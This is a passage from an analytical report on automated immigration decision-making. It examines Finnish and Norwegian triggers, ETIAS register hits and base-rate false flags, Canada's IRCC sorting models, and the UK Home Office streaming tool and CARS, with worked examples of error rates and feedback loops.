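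The central unit was slower. Several files had taken three to five months to reach it, and several examinations had gone on for six months or longer. In two of the oldest open cases, the unit had held the documents for 16 months in one and nearly 20 months in the other. The inspectors looked at selected files, so these times are not averages, but a case with both delays would have waited at least nine months more.

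At two euros a day, nine months of delay costs about 540 euros. If staff time costs 40 euros and a wrong grant costs 5,000, the check would pay for itself only when more than 11 per cent of the grants were wrong. An agency worried about national security may put the cost of wrongly granting citizenship at ten times that, which brings the limit back to about 1.2 per cent. Andersson objected to adding another slow step to a process that already took years, but did not question the need for stronger checks. Riksdagens ombudsmän pointed out that documents may expire during the wait and become harder to examine.

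The inspection also found harm that is hard to measure in money. Two applicants did not get their passports back in time for a journey, and one cancelled the trip, although the agency has no legal power to keep a passport against the applicant's will. This would be a small loss in the formula, but the ombudsman treated such delays as a risk to the right to leave a country, which the European Convention on Human Rights protects. Until a few months before the inspection, applicants who took their documents back could also lose their place in the queue for examination.

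The same-day checks in Norrköping suggest that a trigger can apply to everyone without much harm if the first check is quick and early and only cases that raise real doubts go to specialists. If officials clear almost every referred case after a long wait, the agency should narrow the trigger or check the same fact at the start of the process.

Triggers that never fire are easier to overlook. Migri's student criteria still exclude applications submitted before 19 October 2023. By late 2026 such an application would be more than three years old, so probably none are still pending and the trigger does no harm. But a trigger can also never fire because it reads a field that nobody fills in any more. Testing it with an invented case that should set it off will show whether it still works.

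### Exclusions that fall on one group

A trigger can affect some people far more than others even if it doesn't mention nationality or disability. In Norway, applicants from countries where passports are poor or scarce get fewer automated decisions. The asylum trigger for Finnish student permits affects people from the countries that refugees come from, and it applies even if the claim was made long ago and has nothing to do with their studies.

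The Finnish Immigration Service argues that its system treats all similar applications the same way. This is true of the cases that stay on the automated track, but the people who set the limits of that track have already decided which applications count as similar.

Finland's criteria for automated citizenship decisions require the applicant to hold another citizenship, so stateless people always go to an official. There is good reason for this, because establishing that someone is stateless requires officials to examine the law and practice of each country to which the person has a relevant connection. The person also has to show that none of these countries regards them as a citizen, and Arbeids- og inkluderingsdepartementet describes how hard such evidence is to obtain. But the 1954 UN convention on stateless persons also aims to make it easier for them to become citizens, and an exclusion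 that lengthens their wait works against that aim. If an official established statelessness in an earlier permit case, the system could perhaps rely on that finding.

An agency can check whether a trigger is too broad for one group by comparing officials' decisions on the cases it refers from each group. If officials refuse 4 per cent of the referred cases in one group and 0.5 per cent in another, the second group faces delays for reviews that rarely lead to a refusal. Separate limits for each nationality would raise the problem of equal treatment again, so the better remedy is usually a more precise test of the fact that first concerned the agency.

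### Publishing the triggers or keeping them back

In Finland, applicants can work out why they did not get an automated decision by comparing their circumstances with the published criteria, although they will learn little from a general phrase such as "individual assessment".

Norwegian citizenship applicants are told much less. UDI does not notify them when their case leaves the automated track and says it cannot tell them why, though it assures them that a referral does not mean anything is wrong, according to UDI's *Automatic processing of applications for Norwegian citizenship*. Applicants usually get an answer within three months if the whole process is automatic and wait longer if it is not. UDI advises them to meet all the requirements and bring every document on their checklist to the police, and warns that deleting an application and submitting a new one will only lengthen the wait.

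The main argument for publishing the limits is fairness, because applicants who know them can request the right permit length or find a missing document before applying. Publication also lets outsiders notice exclusions that the agency has stopped thinking about. They can see the Swedish-language trigger only because Migri put it on a public list.

The duty to give reasons supports the same conclusion. Sivilombudet says reasons allow people to check, understand and control the decisions authorities make about them. A referral is only a step towards a decision, so the duty probably doesn't cover it directly. But an applicant who waits a year and then gets citizenship has no refusal to appeal and may never learn what caused the delay.

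Some triggers can't be gamed, so the usual argument for keeping triggers secret doesn't apply to them. Nobody can undo an earlier removal decision, for example. In other cases the agency should welcome the change in behaviour. In February 2020, newsinenglish.no's *Dual citizenship subject to delay* (2020) advised applicants to wait for a police appointment before ordering the certificate, which took only about two weeks to get, and applicants who followed that advice gave UDI better evidence.

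Gaming is a more serious problem where the system relies on an applicant's own word. If applicants know which answer leads to a quick grant and which leads to an official, some will give the first even if it is false. Relatives might also apply a week apart to avoid a trigger for joint applications, even though the delay doesn't change the facts of their cases. The agency can reduce this risk by checking answers against a register. It also has good reason to keep the exact settings of its fraud checks from applicants, as long as an outside supervisor can see them, but that does not justify hiding an age limit or a language exclusion.

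UDI has a better argument against individual notices: the reason may disappear when it next improves its rules. A notice could also prompt calls that take up officials' time. Still, A-2 Norge and Menon Economics describe how UDI's caseworker system already shows which conditions it has cleared and which need a closer look. A message saying that UDI has no language test result on file would need little new data, and the applicant could send the result while the case was still in the queue.

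## Register checks and the flags they raise

An agency has to search databases kept by the police, other authorities or other countries to find out whether another country has banned a student from entering. It can't rely on the application form, because the student may leave the ban out or not know about it. If the search finds a record, it raises a register flag, which stops automatic processing until an official has assessed the record. The search is easy to automate, but it is much harder to establish whether the record is about this applicant and whether it matters for the permit.

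### From the query to the flag

A register check starts with a query, in which the agency's system sends details about the applicant to a database. Sending more details makes it easier to tell people apart. ETIAS, the European Union's planned system for authorising visa-free travellers, will query the Schengen Information System (SIS), Europe's shared database of alerts about people and documents. *Regulation (EU) 2021/1152 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) allows it to send 13 kinds of data, including the surname at birth, aliases, place of birth, all nationalities and the number of the travel document.

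The next step is to look for a match, which EU law on linked databases, as reproduced by EU Monitor, defines as a correspondence found by an automated comparison of personal data. This leaves open how close the correspondence has to be. Suppose Mariam Haddad, born on 4 March 1999, applies for a permit, and a register contains a Maryam Hadad, born on 3 April 1999. These may be two women, or a clerk may have spelled the name differently and swapped the day and the month. If the record is hers, a rule based on exact agreement will miss it. Allowing for both differences will find it, but will also match other applicants to records that aren't theirs.

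A passport number would settle many of these cases, but people renew their passports, and some records have no number. For ETIAS, the European Commission will set out in separate legislation when an application counts as matching a record. Those conditions will affect the number of flags as much as the contents of the databases do.

The query then returns a possible match, no match or an error. An error leaves the check unfinished. "No match" means only that no record was close enough under the matching rule.

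The final step is to read the result, which in Finland an official does even when the system goes on to decide the case. An official must also verify the applicant's identity. The Finnish Immigration Service already used automation to search registers for its officials before October 2023, so the first automated decisions apparently did not change who reads the results. Its announcement does not distinguish between matches and empty results. Officials would save far more time by reading only the matches, but the agency would then depend on the matching rule to find every relevant record.

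### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 10,000 people apply and 10 of them are on a register of people banned from entry. The check finds 90 per cent of those 10 and wrongly matches 1 per cent of everyone else.

```
Correct flags:      10 × 0.90     =    9
Wrong flags:     9,990 × 0.01     =  100 (rounded)
All flags:           9 + 100      =  109
Share correct:       9 / 109      =  8%
```

The check wrongly flags only 1 per cent of people without a record, yet about 92 per cent of its flags are wrong. People without a record outnumber those with one by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces more wrong flags than there are banned people.

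The share of correct flags depends heavily on how rare true matches are and how often the check matches the wrong person:

| True matches among 10,000 | Share of them found | Others wrongly matched | Flags | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 1% | 109 | 8% |
| 10 | 100% | 1% | 110 | 9% |
| 10 | 90% | 0.1% | 19 | 47% |
| 100 | 90% | 1% | 189 | 48% |
| 1 | 90% | 1% | 101 | 1% |

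Cutting wrong matches to a tenth of their number raises the share of flags that are correct to almost half, while finding every banned person hardly changes it. An agency that wants more reliable flags should therefore usually try to tell people apart better, for instance by adding a place of birth or a document number to the query.

If the agency refused everyone with a flag, it would turn away 100 people because of somebody else's record and still grant a permit to one banned person. The flag is useful, though, for choosing which files to review, because about 8 per cent of flagged applicants are banned, compared with 0.1 per cent of all applicants. At the invented costs used earlier for setting limits, 60 euros for a review and 5,000 for a wrong grant, reviewing the 109 flagged files would cost about 6,500 euros and prevent 45,000 euros of harm, if officials recognise all nine true matches.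 Reviewing all 10,000 files would cost 600,000 euros and prevent 50,000 euros of harm.

Security threats are much rarer than this. Newsbomb's *Επιστολή Φον ντερ Λάιεν* (2026) reports figures that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, gave in October 2026 from the EU's Entry/Exit System, which records border crossings by visitors from outside the EU. The system had recorded more than 204 million entries and exits and over 1,750 cases of people considered a threat to internal security. That is about one case per 117,000 crossings, although many people cross more than once and the figure covers only threats that someone identified. With the error rates from the example, about one flag in 1,300 would be correct. For half the flags to be correct, the check could wrongly match only about one crossing in 130,000, and matching on names and dates of birth probably can't be that accurate.

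Searching more registers produces more false flags. If each of eight registers wrongly matched 1 per cent of people, independently of the others, nearly 8 per cent of applicants with no record in any of them would get at least one flag. In practice the errors overlap, since someone with a common name is likely to match strangers in several registers. The overlap reduces the number of people flagged but concentrates the delays on the same people.

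### How ETIAS handles a match

People who can visit most of Europe without a visa will apply online for an ETIAS authorisation before travelling, and the system will issue most authorisations without anyone reviewing the application. ETIAS was not operating in early December 2026. In August, Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) reported an indefinite delay. Von der Leyen has since announced a launch in 2027, according to Kurir's *Uskoro nova pravila putovanja u Evropsku uniju!*, but the Commission will set a date only when all the conditions are met. Narcity's *Les Canadiens devront payer pour voyager dans 30 pays d'Europe*, citing the Polish press, reports that Poland expects the launch between April and June.

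The design therefore has no record with real applicants yet, but it is set out in unusual detail in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018). An application goes through these steps:

1. The system checks that the form is complete and the fee has arrived. It opens a file and links it to any earlier application from the same person.
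2. It compares the file with its own earlier files, SIS, the Entry/Exit System, the visa database, the asylum database Eurodac, data from the police agency Europol and two Interpol databases. It also uses a watchlist and a set of risk indicators.
3. If nothing matches and the applicant's answers to the background questions raise no concern, the system issues the authorisation.
4. If something matches, which the regulation calls a hit, staff at a central unit have 12 hours to check whether the data really correspond to the applicant. If they don't and there is no other hit, the unit deletes the false hit and the system issues the authorisation.
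5. If the hit is correct or doubts remain, a national unit in one of the participating countries examines the application and decides.

In step 4, the central unit checks whether the record matches the applicant. In step 5, the national unit assesses what the record means for the application. If an applicant has no hit but answers "yes" to a background question, the application goes straight to a national unit because there is no match to verify.

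What the national unit may do next depends on the record. The European Parliament and Council require a refusal for only two kinds of hit:

| Confirmed hit | What the national unit does |
|---|---|
| Travel document reported lost, stolen or invalid in SIS | Refuses |
| Alert in SIS refusing the person entry and stay | Refuses |
| Travel document reported lost, stolen or invalid to Interpol | Assesses the risk, then decides |
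| Alert in SIS for arrest | Assesses the risk, then decides |
| Earlier overstay, refusal of entry or refused visa | Assesses the risk, then decides |
| Entry on the watchlist | Assesses the security risk, then decides |
| Match with a risk indicator | Assesses the individual case and may never decide automatically |

A passport reported missing leads to refusal if the report is in SIS, but to an assessment if it is in Interpol's database. This may be because countries outside Europe also report documents to Interpol, and a government can cancel the passport of someone it wants to keep from travelling. Even for the two compulsory refusals, a person checks the match first.

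The case normally goes to the country that supplied the record, which should know best why the record exists. If several countries supplied data, the others give an opinion within 60 hours. No reply counts as a positive opinion, but if any country gives a negative one, the responsible country must refuse the authorisation. Europol has the same deadline, but a national unit can issue an authorisation against its advice if the unit records its reasons.

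The same record can also affect one applicant but not another. For relatives of EU citizens who have free movement rights, the system doesn't search for overstays or entries in Eurodac. If such a relative has an entry ban in SIS, the national unit must find out why and ignore the ban if it is based on a risk of illegal immigration. Some alerts don't affect anyone's right to travel. When an applicant matches an alert for a missing person, the central unit verifies the match and the country that entered the alert is notified, but the match alone doesn't delay the authorisation.

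Unlike the other checks, risk indicators are part of what the regulation calls screening rules, an algorithm that compares each application with profiles of groups. A profile can combine age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation. The Commission specifies the risks, partly from statistics about groups with unusually many overstays or refusals, and the central unit writes the profiles based on those risks.

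A hit on a risk indicator means that the applicant fits a profile based on other people, and it can occur even if nobody has ever recorded anything about the applicant. The central unit can confirm that the applicant has the age and occupation in the profile, but this does not show what the applicant intends to do. Suppose that 1 per cent of all travellers overstay, compared with 3 per cent of those who fit a certain profile. People who fit the profile are three times as likely to overstay as travellers overall, but 97 per cent of those flagged would still leave on time.

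The regulation bars the profiles from relying on sex or age alone or using information that reveals such things as ethnic origin or religion, but it allows them to use nationality. The Commission must review the underlying risks at least every six months. Refusals also feed back into the statistics, so if national units refuse more people from a flagged group because they examine that group more closely, the higher refusal rate can seem to justify the profile.

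### Norway's monthly transfer to the security service

How long Norwegian citizenship applicants wait for their security check depends largely on the day of the month when their case reaches UDI. A-2 Norge and Menon Economics found in 2022 that a security officer at UDI sends the cases to the police security service on the 15th of each month. The check can take little more than three weeks for a case that arrives on the 14th, but the full seven for one that arrives on the 16th.

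If cases arrive evenly through the month, they wait an average of about 15 days for the transfer, or 36 days including the security service's work. If the service still needed three weeks for each batch, weekly transfers would cut the average total wait to about 25 days and the longest to four weeks. UDI could try this without changing any processing rules, though smaller and more frequent batches might mean more work for the service.

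The delay from the security check matters most to applicants with the simplest cases. Applicants whose cases need a caseworker may wait a year anyway, so a few weeks at the start make little difference. When the system can grant a case at once, the check can be nearly the whole wait after the appointment. Notifications from Nordic citizens normally skip the check.

UDI introduced the systematic check as part of the automation project. Before then, it was largely up to each caseworker to notice that an applicant might threaten national security or raise a foreign policy concern, and to ask the security service about it. Automated grants involve no caseworker who could notice such concerns. Checking nearly everyone treats applicants more consistently and relies less on one person's alertness. It also avoids the weaknesses of a risk profile, which a rule for picking out doubtful cases would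 have shared.

It is harder to say whether the check is worth the delay. A-2 Norge and Menon Economics had no contact with the security service and learned nothing about what it assesses, so their evaluation gives no figure for how often the service finds a real concern. Without that figure, nobody can do the base-rate example's calculation for Norway.

### When the register is wrong

Both the base-rate example and the ETIAS rules mostly concern matching errors. A check can also match the right person to a record that is out of date, wrong or incomplete.

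Old entries are a problem because a database search ignores the age of a record unless it is programmed to consider it. ETIAS counts past overstays as well as current ones, so an overstay from years ago raises a flag for as long as the record exists. The register's retention period therefore matters as much as the rule used to check its records. For relatives of EU citizens, the European Parliament and Council set a retention period for the application file of five years after a refusal. If the entry that led to the refusal is deleted from its register sooner, ETIAS must delete the file within seven days. A national agency that copies a flag into its own case system needs a similar link to the source, or the flag will remain after the original record is deleted.

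Identity errors can be harder to correct. A register may list two people under one name, or one person under two names. ETIAS checks for travel documents that appear in another application with different identity details. A mismatch could mean a borrowed passport, but it could equally result from a typing error or a surname changed after marriage. If an official clears the flag but nobody corrects the register, the same person will be stopped again on their next application.

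The European Parliament and Council require the ETIAS central unit to report regularly on false hits to the Commission and eu-LISA, the agency responsible for building the system. An immigration agency could do the same on a smaller scale by counting cleared flags for each register and each matching rule. If a register produces 200 flags in a year and none of them reveals a real concern, the agency needs better data or a narrower query.

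In a system that only grants permits, missing records are more dangerous than wrong ones because they raise no flag. If a removal decision never reached the register, the search finds nothing, the grant goes ahead and nobody complains. A wrong entry causes a delay, and the applicant will sooner or later ask about it. An agency that judges its registers by complaints will therefore think that wrong entries are common and missing ones rare.

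Even a correct record may contain too little information to decide an application. The EU has set up a central system to identify which member states hold information on the convictions of people from outside the EU. A match shows an official which country to ask, but not whether the conviction was for murder or for something irrelevant to the application.

The law can also deny an agency information it needs, as with the police registers that were closed to UDI in collective protection cases. Similarly, ETIAS staff may see only what they strictly need for their task, and Europol may not see an applicant's education even when it gives an opinion on the case.

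When an agency may not read a register itself, it can often lawfully have an authority with access search it and return only "clear" or "not clear". This protects privacy and gives the system an answer it can use. It works for grants, which require only a "clear" result. But an official who receives "not clear" can't tell whether the record is old, trivial or about somebody else. Before refusing an application, the official needs to find out what the record contains, or at least have someone with access confirm that it concerns the applicant and is still valid.

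### Checks after the permit is granted

A register check reflects only the day on which it ran, so the Finnish Immigration Service monitors student permits after granting them. Its chief digital officer, Anna Cheung, presented the monitoring and the automated decisions as parts of one development that lets the agency issue permits efficiently and still follow what happens afterwards.

For such monitoring, the agency can repeat its queries at intervals, or the register can notify the agency when something changes. ETIAS will use notifications for part of this work. SIS is to notify it automatically of new entry bans and newly reported documents, and the authorities can then revoke an authorisation they have already issued. Notifications are quick and avoid unnecessary searches, but they depend on somebody making an entry. If a student never enrols, there may be no new entry to trigger a notification,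 and the agency will find out only by querying the register again.

A result from the monitoring can lead an official to reopen the case. For example, a university's register may show no current enrolment for a student. The student may have dropped out, moved to another university or taken a term off for illness, or the university may be late in updating its records. The official has to find out the reason before considering whether to withdraw the permit. Under Finnish law, an official has to make the withdrawal decision where there is no right to rectification, because a withdrawal isn't a grant.

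A wrong flag also does more damage at this stage, because a student already in Finland could lose a home, a job and a partly finished degree, while an applicant abroad who is stopped by mistake loses time. The agency therefore has good reason to demand stronger evidence before it acts on these flags than on flags raised before a first grant.

Repeating a check produces more wrong flags. If a monthly check wrongly matches 0.1 per cent of 10,000 permit holders, it produces 10 wrong flags a month and 120 a year. Many of these will probably be for the same few people, who share a name and date of birth with someone in the register. When an official finds that a record belongs to somebody else, the agency should store that finding and raise the flag again only if the record or the permit holder's details change.

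Monitoring can also uncover permits that the system should never have granted, but only if the missing information has since been added to a register. For example, if the system granted a permit because a removal decision was absent from the register, monthly searches of that register will not reveal the error until someone enters the decision.

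## Sorting applications by complexity or risk

Canada's immigration department uses sorting models to find applications so routine that it can approve part of each one without an officer. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, sorts visit visa applications to decide which grade of officer handles each one and how closely to check it.

### How the Canadian models work

A visitor to Canada has to be eligible, which means meeting the requirements for the visa, and admissible, which depends on security and criminal checks. A tool can settle eligibility and leave admissibility to an officer. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, a guide from the immigration department, sets out the steps:

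1. The tool sorts applications by complexity.
2. Complex applications go to an officer for a full review.
3. The tool approves the eligibility of routine applications.
4. An officer checks the admissibility of these applicants and makes the final decision. The officer can overturn the tool's approval.

The tools never refuse an application or recommend refusal, and officers approve most of the applications that the tools do not treat as routine. Since an officer makes the final decision, granting a visa this way is not an automated decision. But the tools save time only if officers do not assess eligibility again, so in many cases the tool has probably determined that part of the decision.

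Officers write some of the rules from experience, and machine learning produces others by searching large numbers of past applications for the kinds that officers were likely to approve. Both kinds have an "if-then" form that people can read. Lawyers check them against Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms, migration officers check that they are relevant to the programme, and data analysts check that they group applications consistently. The system cannot add or change rules by itself.

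IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists nine tools that approve all or part of an application:

| What the tool can approve | Applications | Who or what produced the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Visitor visas from abroad, visitor records, and spouses or partners applying in Canada or abroad | Officers and past data |
| Eligibility | Work permit extensions, post-graduation work permits and International Experience Canada work permits | Officers only |
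| The sponsor's part | Privately sponsored refugees | Officers only |
| The whole application | Some electronic travel authorisations and some emergency travel applications from Ukrainians | Officers only |

Only the two tools in the last row make automated decisions, and they use no rules derived from past data. Wherever the department uses such rules, an officer makes the final decision. None of the tools handles citizenship.

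Nine other tools only assign applications to officers with suitable experience. A study permit application counts as less complex, for example, if the applicant is under 21, has included every document and has no adverse information on file. The department does not have to assess the impact of tools like these because, in its view, they neither make nor recommend a decision.

### What the Canadian impact assessments cover

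By December 2023 the department had published seven Algorithmic Impact Assessments, according to IRCC's *Q-1772* (2023), a reply to a parliamentary question. The models for overseas visitor visas and for spouses in Canada both scored level II. The Treasury Board's directive does not require an officer at that level, so the department keeps more human involvement than it has to. Canada's Open Government Portal added an assessment of a model for study permit extensions in November 2025. The system for electronic travel authorisations can grant them outright, but it has no assessment because the department built it before assessments became compulsory.

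The outside review of the visitor visa model predates the model's wider use. The National Research Council reviewed the model in 2018, when it handled applications from China and India. According to IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* record, that review does not cover everything in the directive, which took effect a year later. In January 2022, the department extended the model to all visitor visa applications from outside Canada (IRCC, 2022). A pattern in Chinese and Indian applications may not hold for applicants from Nigeria or Brazil, whose records and reasons for travel differ.

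The department says it routinely checks that the tools' results are consistent with those of a full human review. These checks would reveal a model that approves people whom officers would refuse, but not a mistake that the model and the officers share, because the officers' decisions are the standard of comparison. In describing the checks, the department gives no error rates and does not mention comparing results by nationality. There is some testing for unequal effects, as the portal's keywords for the International Experience Canada model include a peer review and "GBA Plus", the Canadian government's method for analysing how a policy affects different groups.

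### How a model repeats past decisions

Suppose two groups of applicants are equally qualified. Officers have approved 90 per cent of group A but only 70 per cent of group B, perhaps because they distrust bank statements from the country where most of group B live. A model trained on these decisions treats a group as routine if officers approved at least 85 per cent of it, so it treats group A as routine but not group B.

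| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused when officers assessed everyone | 100 | 300 |
| Route under the model | Automatic approval of eligibility | Full review by an officer |
| Refused on eligibility under the model | 0 | 300 |

The gap between the groups has grown from 200 refusals to 300, although the model has refused nobody. Group A no longer faces the review in which officers used to refuse 100 of its members, while group B faces the same officers as before. If the department then retrains the model on the new results, in which group A's approval rate is 100 per cent, the model will link group A to approval even more strongly. The example assumes that officers never overturn an automatic approval, and the gap would grow less if they often did.

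Keeping refusals out of automation prevents one serious harm, since a bad pattern in the data cannot cause a refusal by itself. An officer who opens a file from group B may see that the bank statements are sound. But the 700 people in group B whom officers approve still wait longer than people in group A, and the model does not address the distrust that led to the other 300 refusals.

Deleting nationality from the data might not help much, because a model can find the same pattern in place of residence or travel history. The data also don't show whether refused visitors would have gone home on time, which is the most useful fact about them. A model can therefore learn whom officers trusted without any measure of how often they were wrong to distrust someone. An agency can at least leave automatic approvals out of the training data and have officers assess a random sample of routine cases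 in full.

### Britain's streaming tool, 2015 to 2020

The Home Office introduced its "streaming tool" in 2015. The tool asked a series of yes/no questions about each application and rated it green, amber or red for risk. It drew on data about known abuses, such as breaches of visa conditions, and on nationality. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration's *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*, from 2017, gives these figures for visit visas at the Croydon office in January and February of that year, with the daily targets for officers:

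| Rating | Applications | Refused | Decisions expected per officer per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 3.6% | 75 |
| Amber | 3,662 | 18.9% | 35 |
| Red | 6,421 | 51.4% | 25 |

Officers refused red applications 14 times as often as green ones. A tool that finds weak applications should produce such a gap, so this does not prove that the rating influenced officers. But the rating may have influenced them through their targets, which, over a working day of seven and a half hours, allowed six minutes for a green application and 18 for a red one. An officer with three times as long is more likely to find a problem.

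The ratings worked less well for people applying to settle in Britain. Croydon granted 72 per cent of the red applications, which were supposed to be riskier, but only 62.5 per cent of the amber ones. Either the tool predicted these cases badly or officers took little notice of it.

The inspectors warned of confirmation bias, in which an officer looks for evidence that supports the rating and gives too little weight to the rest. When the inspectors disputed certain decisions, managers appeared to use the rating to justify those decisions.

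Officers also had to do more work to disagree with the tool than to agree with it. *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme* (Bolt, 2020) describes a rule that officers needed a manager's approval to grant a red application, or to refuse a green one if no extra checks or adverse information had come up. Bolt was confident that officers did not refuse red applications automatically, but he was less sure that they assessed every green application on its merits, since Croydon reportedly granted 99.5 per cent of these.

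In June 2020 the charity Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, supported by Foxglove, which campaigns on technology and rights, asked the High Court to review the tool. UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) reports their argument that the tool was irrational and discriminated by race, which includes nationality under the Equality Act 2010. They also objected that refusals could raise a nationality's risk score and so bring closer scrutiny to its next applicants, a feedback loop like the one in the ETIAS profiles.

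*When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) reports the Home Office's answer that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". On 3 August government lawyers wrote that the Home Office would stop using the tool until it had redesigned the process, and the suspension took effect that week. The department still rejected the charity's allegations, according to Relocate Magazine's *UK abandons racist visa algorithm*. The Home Office stopped using the tool before a hearing, so no court ruled on whether sorting by nationality had been lawful or whether the tool only allocated applications.

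### What replaced it

The first replacement did not use nationality. Neal (2023), in *An inspection of visit visa operations*, lists the four questions that staff answered by hand:

- Has the applicant travelled to the UK or Ireland, or lived in a European Economic Area country, in the past five years?
- Does the trip cost no more than 10 per cent of the applicant's yearly income?
- Has the applicant or their sponsor been in work for the past two years?
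- Will the visit last less than a month?

An application with three positive answers was classed as "non-complex", and a junior officer could deal with it. All others went to a more senior officer. A question about past travel is fairer than one about nationality because it concerns the applicant's own conduct, but it still favours people whose passports let them travel easily.

In October 2021, the Home Office resumed using nationality to sort applications. British law allows officials to examine applicants of some nationalities more rigorously if a minister has authorised it, and the Home Office used a list of nationalities under such an authorisation. In November, it automated part of the sorting with a system it named the Complexity Application Routing Solution (CARS).

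The Home Office has published part of version 4.0 of the rules, in use from April 2023. According to its *Complexity application routing solution (visits) (CARS(V)) (accessible)* (2023), the system first checks each application against contact details from earlier fraud and against risk profiles, which are combinations of features that the department has linked to abuse. Any match makes the application complex. If there is no match, the system looks for a single strong sign either way, such as a declared criminal record or a history of visits that complied with immigration rules. It treats the remaining applications as non-complex if they show at least three of nine weaker signs, including one that officers can easily verify. The public version omits the details of the strongest signs.

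Junior officers may grant a visa but not refuse one, so they pass doubtful applications to a senior colleague. The Home Office says its Complexity Application Routing Solution (CARS) uses "basic algorithms" and does not involve automated decision-making or machine learning. In April 2025 the department introduced a version for relatives of refugees (Home Office, *Complexity application routing solution family reunion protection*, 2025).

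Neal received 42 risk profiles, of which 41 sent applicants to the complex route. They covered 21 nationalities, and each combined nationality with other features. Some were narrow, but one applied to everyone of a certain nationality who sought a six-month visa at a particular place. The Home Office justified it by pointing to the roughly 6 per cent of such applicants who had claimed asylum after getting a visa. The profile did not direct officers to any specific check that might have distinguished these applicants from the rest.

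The inspection shows how hard such profiles are to maintain. Five of the ten equality assessments that inspectors read closely cited Wikipedia for statistics. Reviews of some profiles were more than a year overdue. Staff at one office sent all first-time travellers from Africa to a senior caseworker, and the inspectors could find no clear legal basis for this. Neal concluded that the system appeared to comply with equality law, but that the Home Office had to do more to keep it compliant.

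Part of the feedback loop also remains. The minister's list of nationalities depends on how many people have claimed asylum or how often officers refuse visas under certain rules on deception. Closer scrutiny of a listed nationality can uncover more deception, and the resulting refusals help keep it on the list. This is defensible if the extra refusals are correct. To find out whether the listed nationalities really differ, the Home Office would have to check some applicants from other countries just as closely.

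Inspectors found that CARS had correctly routed 96 of 100 sampled applications under its own criteria, but this result doesn't show whether those criteria pick out the hard cases. There is some evidence that they do. In one week, the extra checks at Croydon uncovered 80 to 100 forgeries, notably more than before CARS, but we can't calculate how often the system was right without the number of files checked.

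The price of the complex route is time. For all applications that reached the Home Office on 1 November 2022, the results were:

| Route | Applications | Decided within 15 working days |
|---|---|---|
| Non-complex | 3,091 | 92% |
| Complex | 2,660 | 50% |
| Moved from non-complex to complex | 529 | 30% |

All these applicants were entitled to the same standard of service. The equality assessments nevertheless stated that routing would have little effect on waiting times, a claim that Neal did not think was reasonable.

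### When routing amounts to deciding

Palmiotto classifies systems by what people do with the output, and adds three categories alongside solely automated decisions. Automated triage sends a case to a particular person or along a particular route. Automated suspicion singles someone out for further investigation, and automated evidence supplies a fact that an official uses to reach the decision. One system can do several of these.

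Canada's electronic travel authorisation is a solely automated decision when the system grants it outright, and its tool for assigning study permit applications is triage. CARS is triage for most applicants, but a risk profile that triggers document checks or an interview looks more like suspicion. The Canadian approval of eligibility is harder to classify because it settles only one of the two questions on which a visa depends. Its classification depends on whether the officer who handles the other question ever reconsiders eligibility.

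The European Commission has called case-management systems low-risk because an official who receives the wrong case can pass it on. Palmiotto compares these systems with hospital triage, where a patient wrongly marked as non-urgent may come to harm before a doctor notices. Being flagged can also harm applicants even if the final decision is favourable. Couples rated red by a British tool for detecting sham marriages could face interviews, home visits and a wedding delay of up to 70 days.

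Agencies reply that officers remain free to disagree with the rating, and the evidence partly supports them. In early 2017, Croydon's officers granted almost half of the visit applications rated red, so a red rating did not decide the case for them. In 2023, several officers told Neal's inspectors that they ignored the CARS result, one of them because routing errors meant they no longer trusted it.

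The reply is weaker for favourable ratings. If officers grant 99.5 per cent of green applications in a few minutes each and need approval to refuse one, the rating is almost the decision itself. The same may be true of Canada's routine applications. Applicants on the slower route lose that advantage because of a rating they cannot see. The SCHUFA ruling on credit scores would help them only if officers relied heavily on the rating when refusing applications.

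An agency could measure how much a rating influences decisions by randomly assigning similar applications to different routes and comparing the results. Comparing refusals before and after August 2020 would be a poor substitute, because the pandemic had cut travel and changed who applied. Neal published decision times for each route but not refusal rates, and the Canadian department says only that officers approve most non-routine applications. It is therefore still unknown in both countries whether the route itself changes the outcome.

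### What Canadian courts have said

The Federal Court has so far focused more on the officer's decision than on the software behind it. In *Haghshenas* (2023), an applicant who had been refused a work permit argued that the decision rested on artificial intelligence. The software was Chinook, which gathers application data into a spreadsheet for officers. The court answered that an officer had made the decision and that its task was to judge whether the decision was reasonable, whatever tools had helped to prepare it. It reasoned that doing otherwise would put process above substance.

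In the law thesis *Fair Process*, Tao (2025) argues that courts cannot properly review a decision without understanding the process that led to it. Tao discusses a second case, *Mehrara*, when examining the limits of a review that starts from the officer's reasons. The criticism is stronger for a sorting model than for a spreadsheet, because an officer's reasons may seem sound without mentioning that a model sent the file for closer scrutiny while approving similar ones. Tao recommends writing procedural protections into the Immigration and Refugee Protection Act so that fewer of these problems reach a court.

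Applicants can challenge software more easily when it supplies evidence than when it routes applications, because the evidence appears in the case against them and a routing result normally does not. Canadian authorities withdrew refugee status from two Somali sisters, Asha Ali Barre and Alia Musa Hosh, mainly because a photo comparison suggested that they were Kenyans who had entered on study permits. The sisters pointed to research showing that facial recognition misidentifies Black women more often. In 2022 the Federal Court found the withdrawal unreasonable and procedurally unfair, as Palmiotto recounts.

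### Sorting models compared with fixed rules

A fixed rule like Finland's tests a legal condition directly, so it gives the right answer if the rule and the data are correct. A sorting model predicts what an officer would have decided, and some of its predictions will be wrong even when it works as designed. If officers have approved 97 per cent of one kind of application, an agency that approves all 100,000 it receives next year would approve about 3,000 that officers would have refused.

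Unlike a fixed rule, prediction can deal with conditions such as the requirement that a visitor intend to leave at the end of the stay, which no register can confirm. Finnish law would leave that judgment to an official, while Canada accepts a small share of errors to answer a large number of visitors faster.

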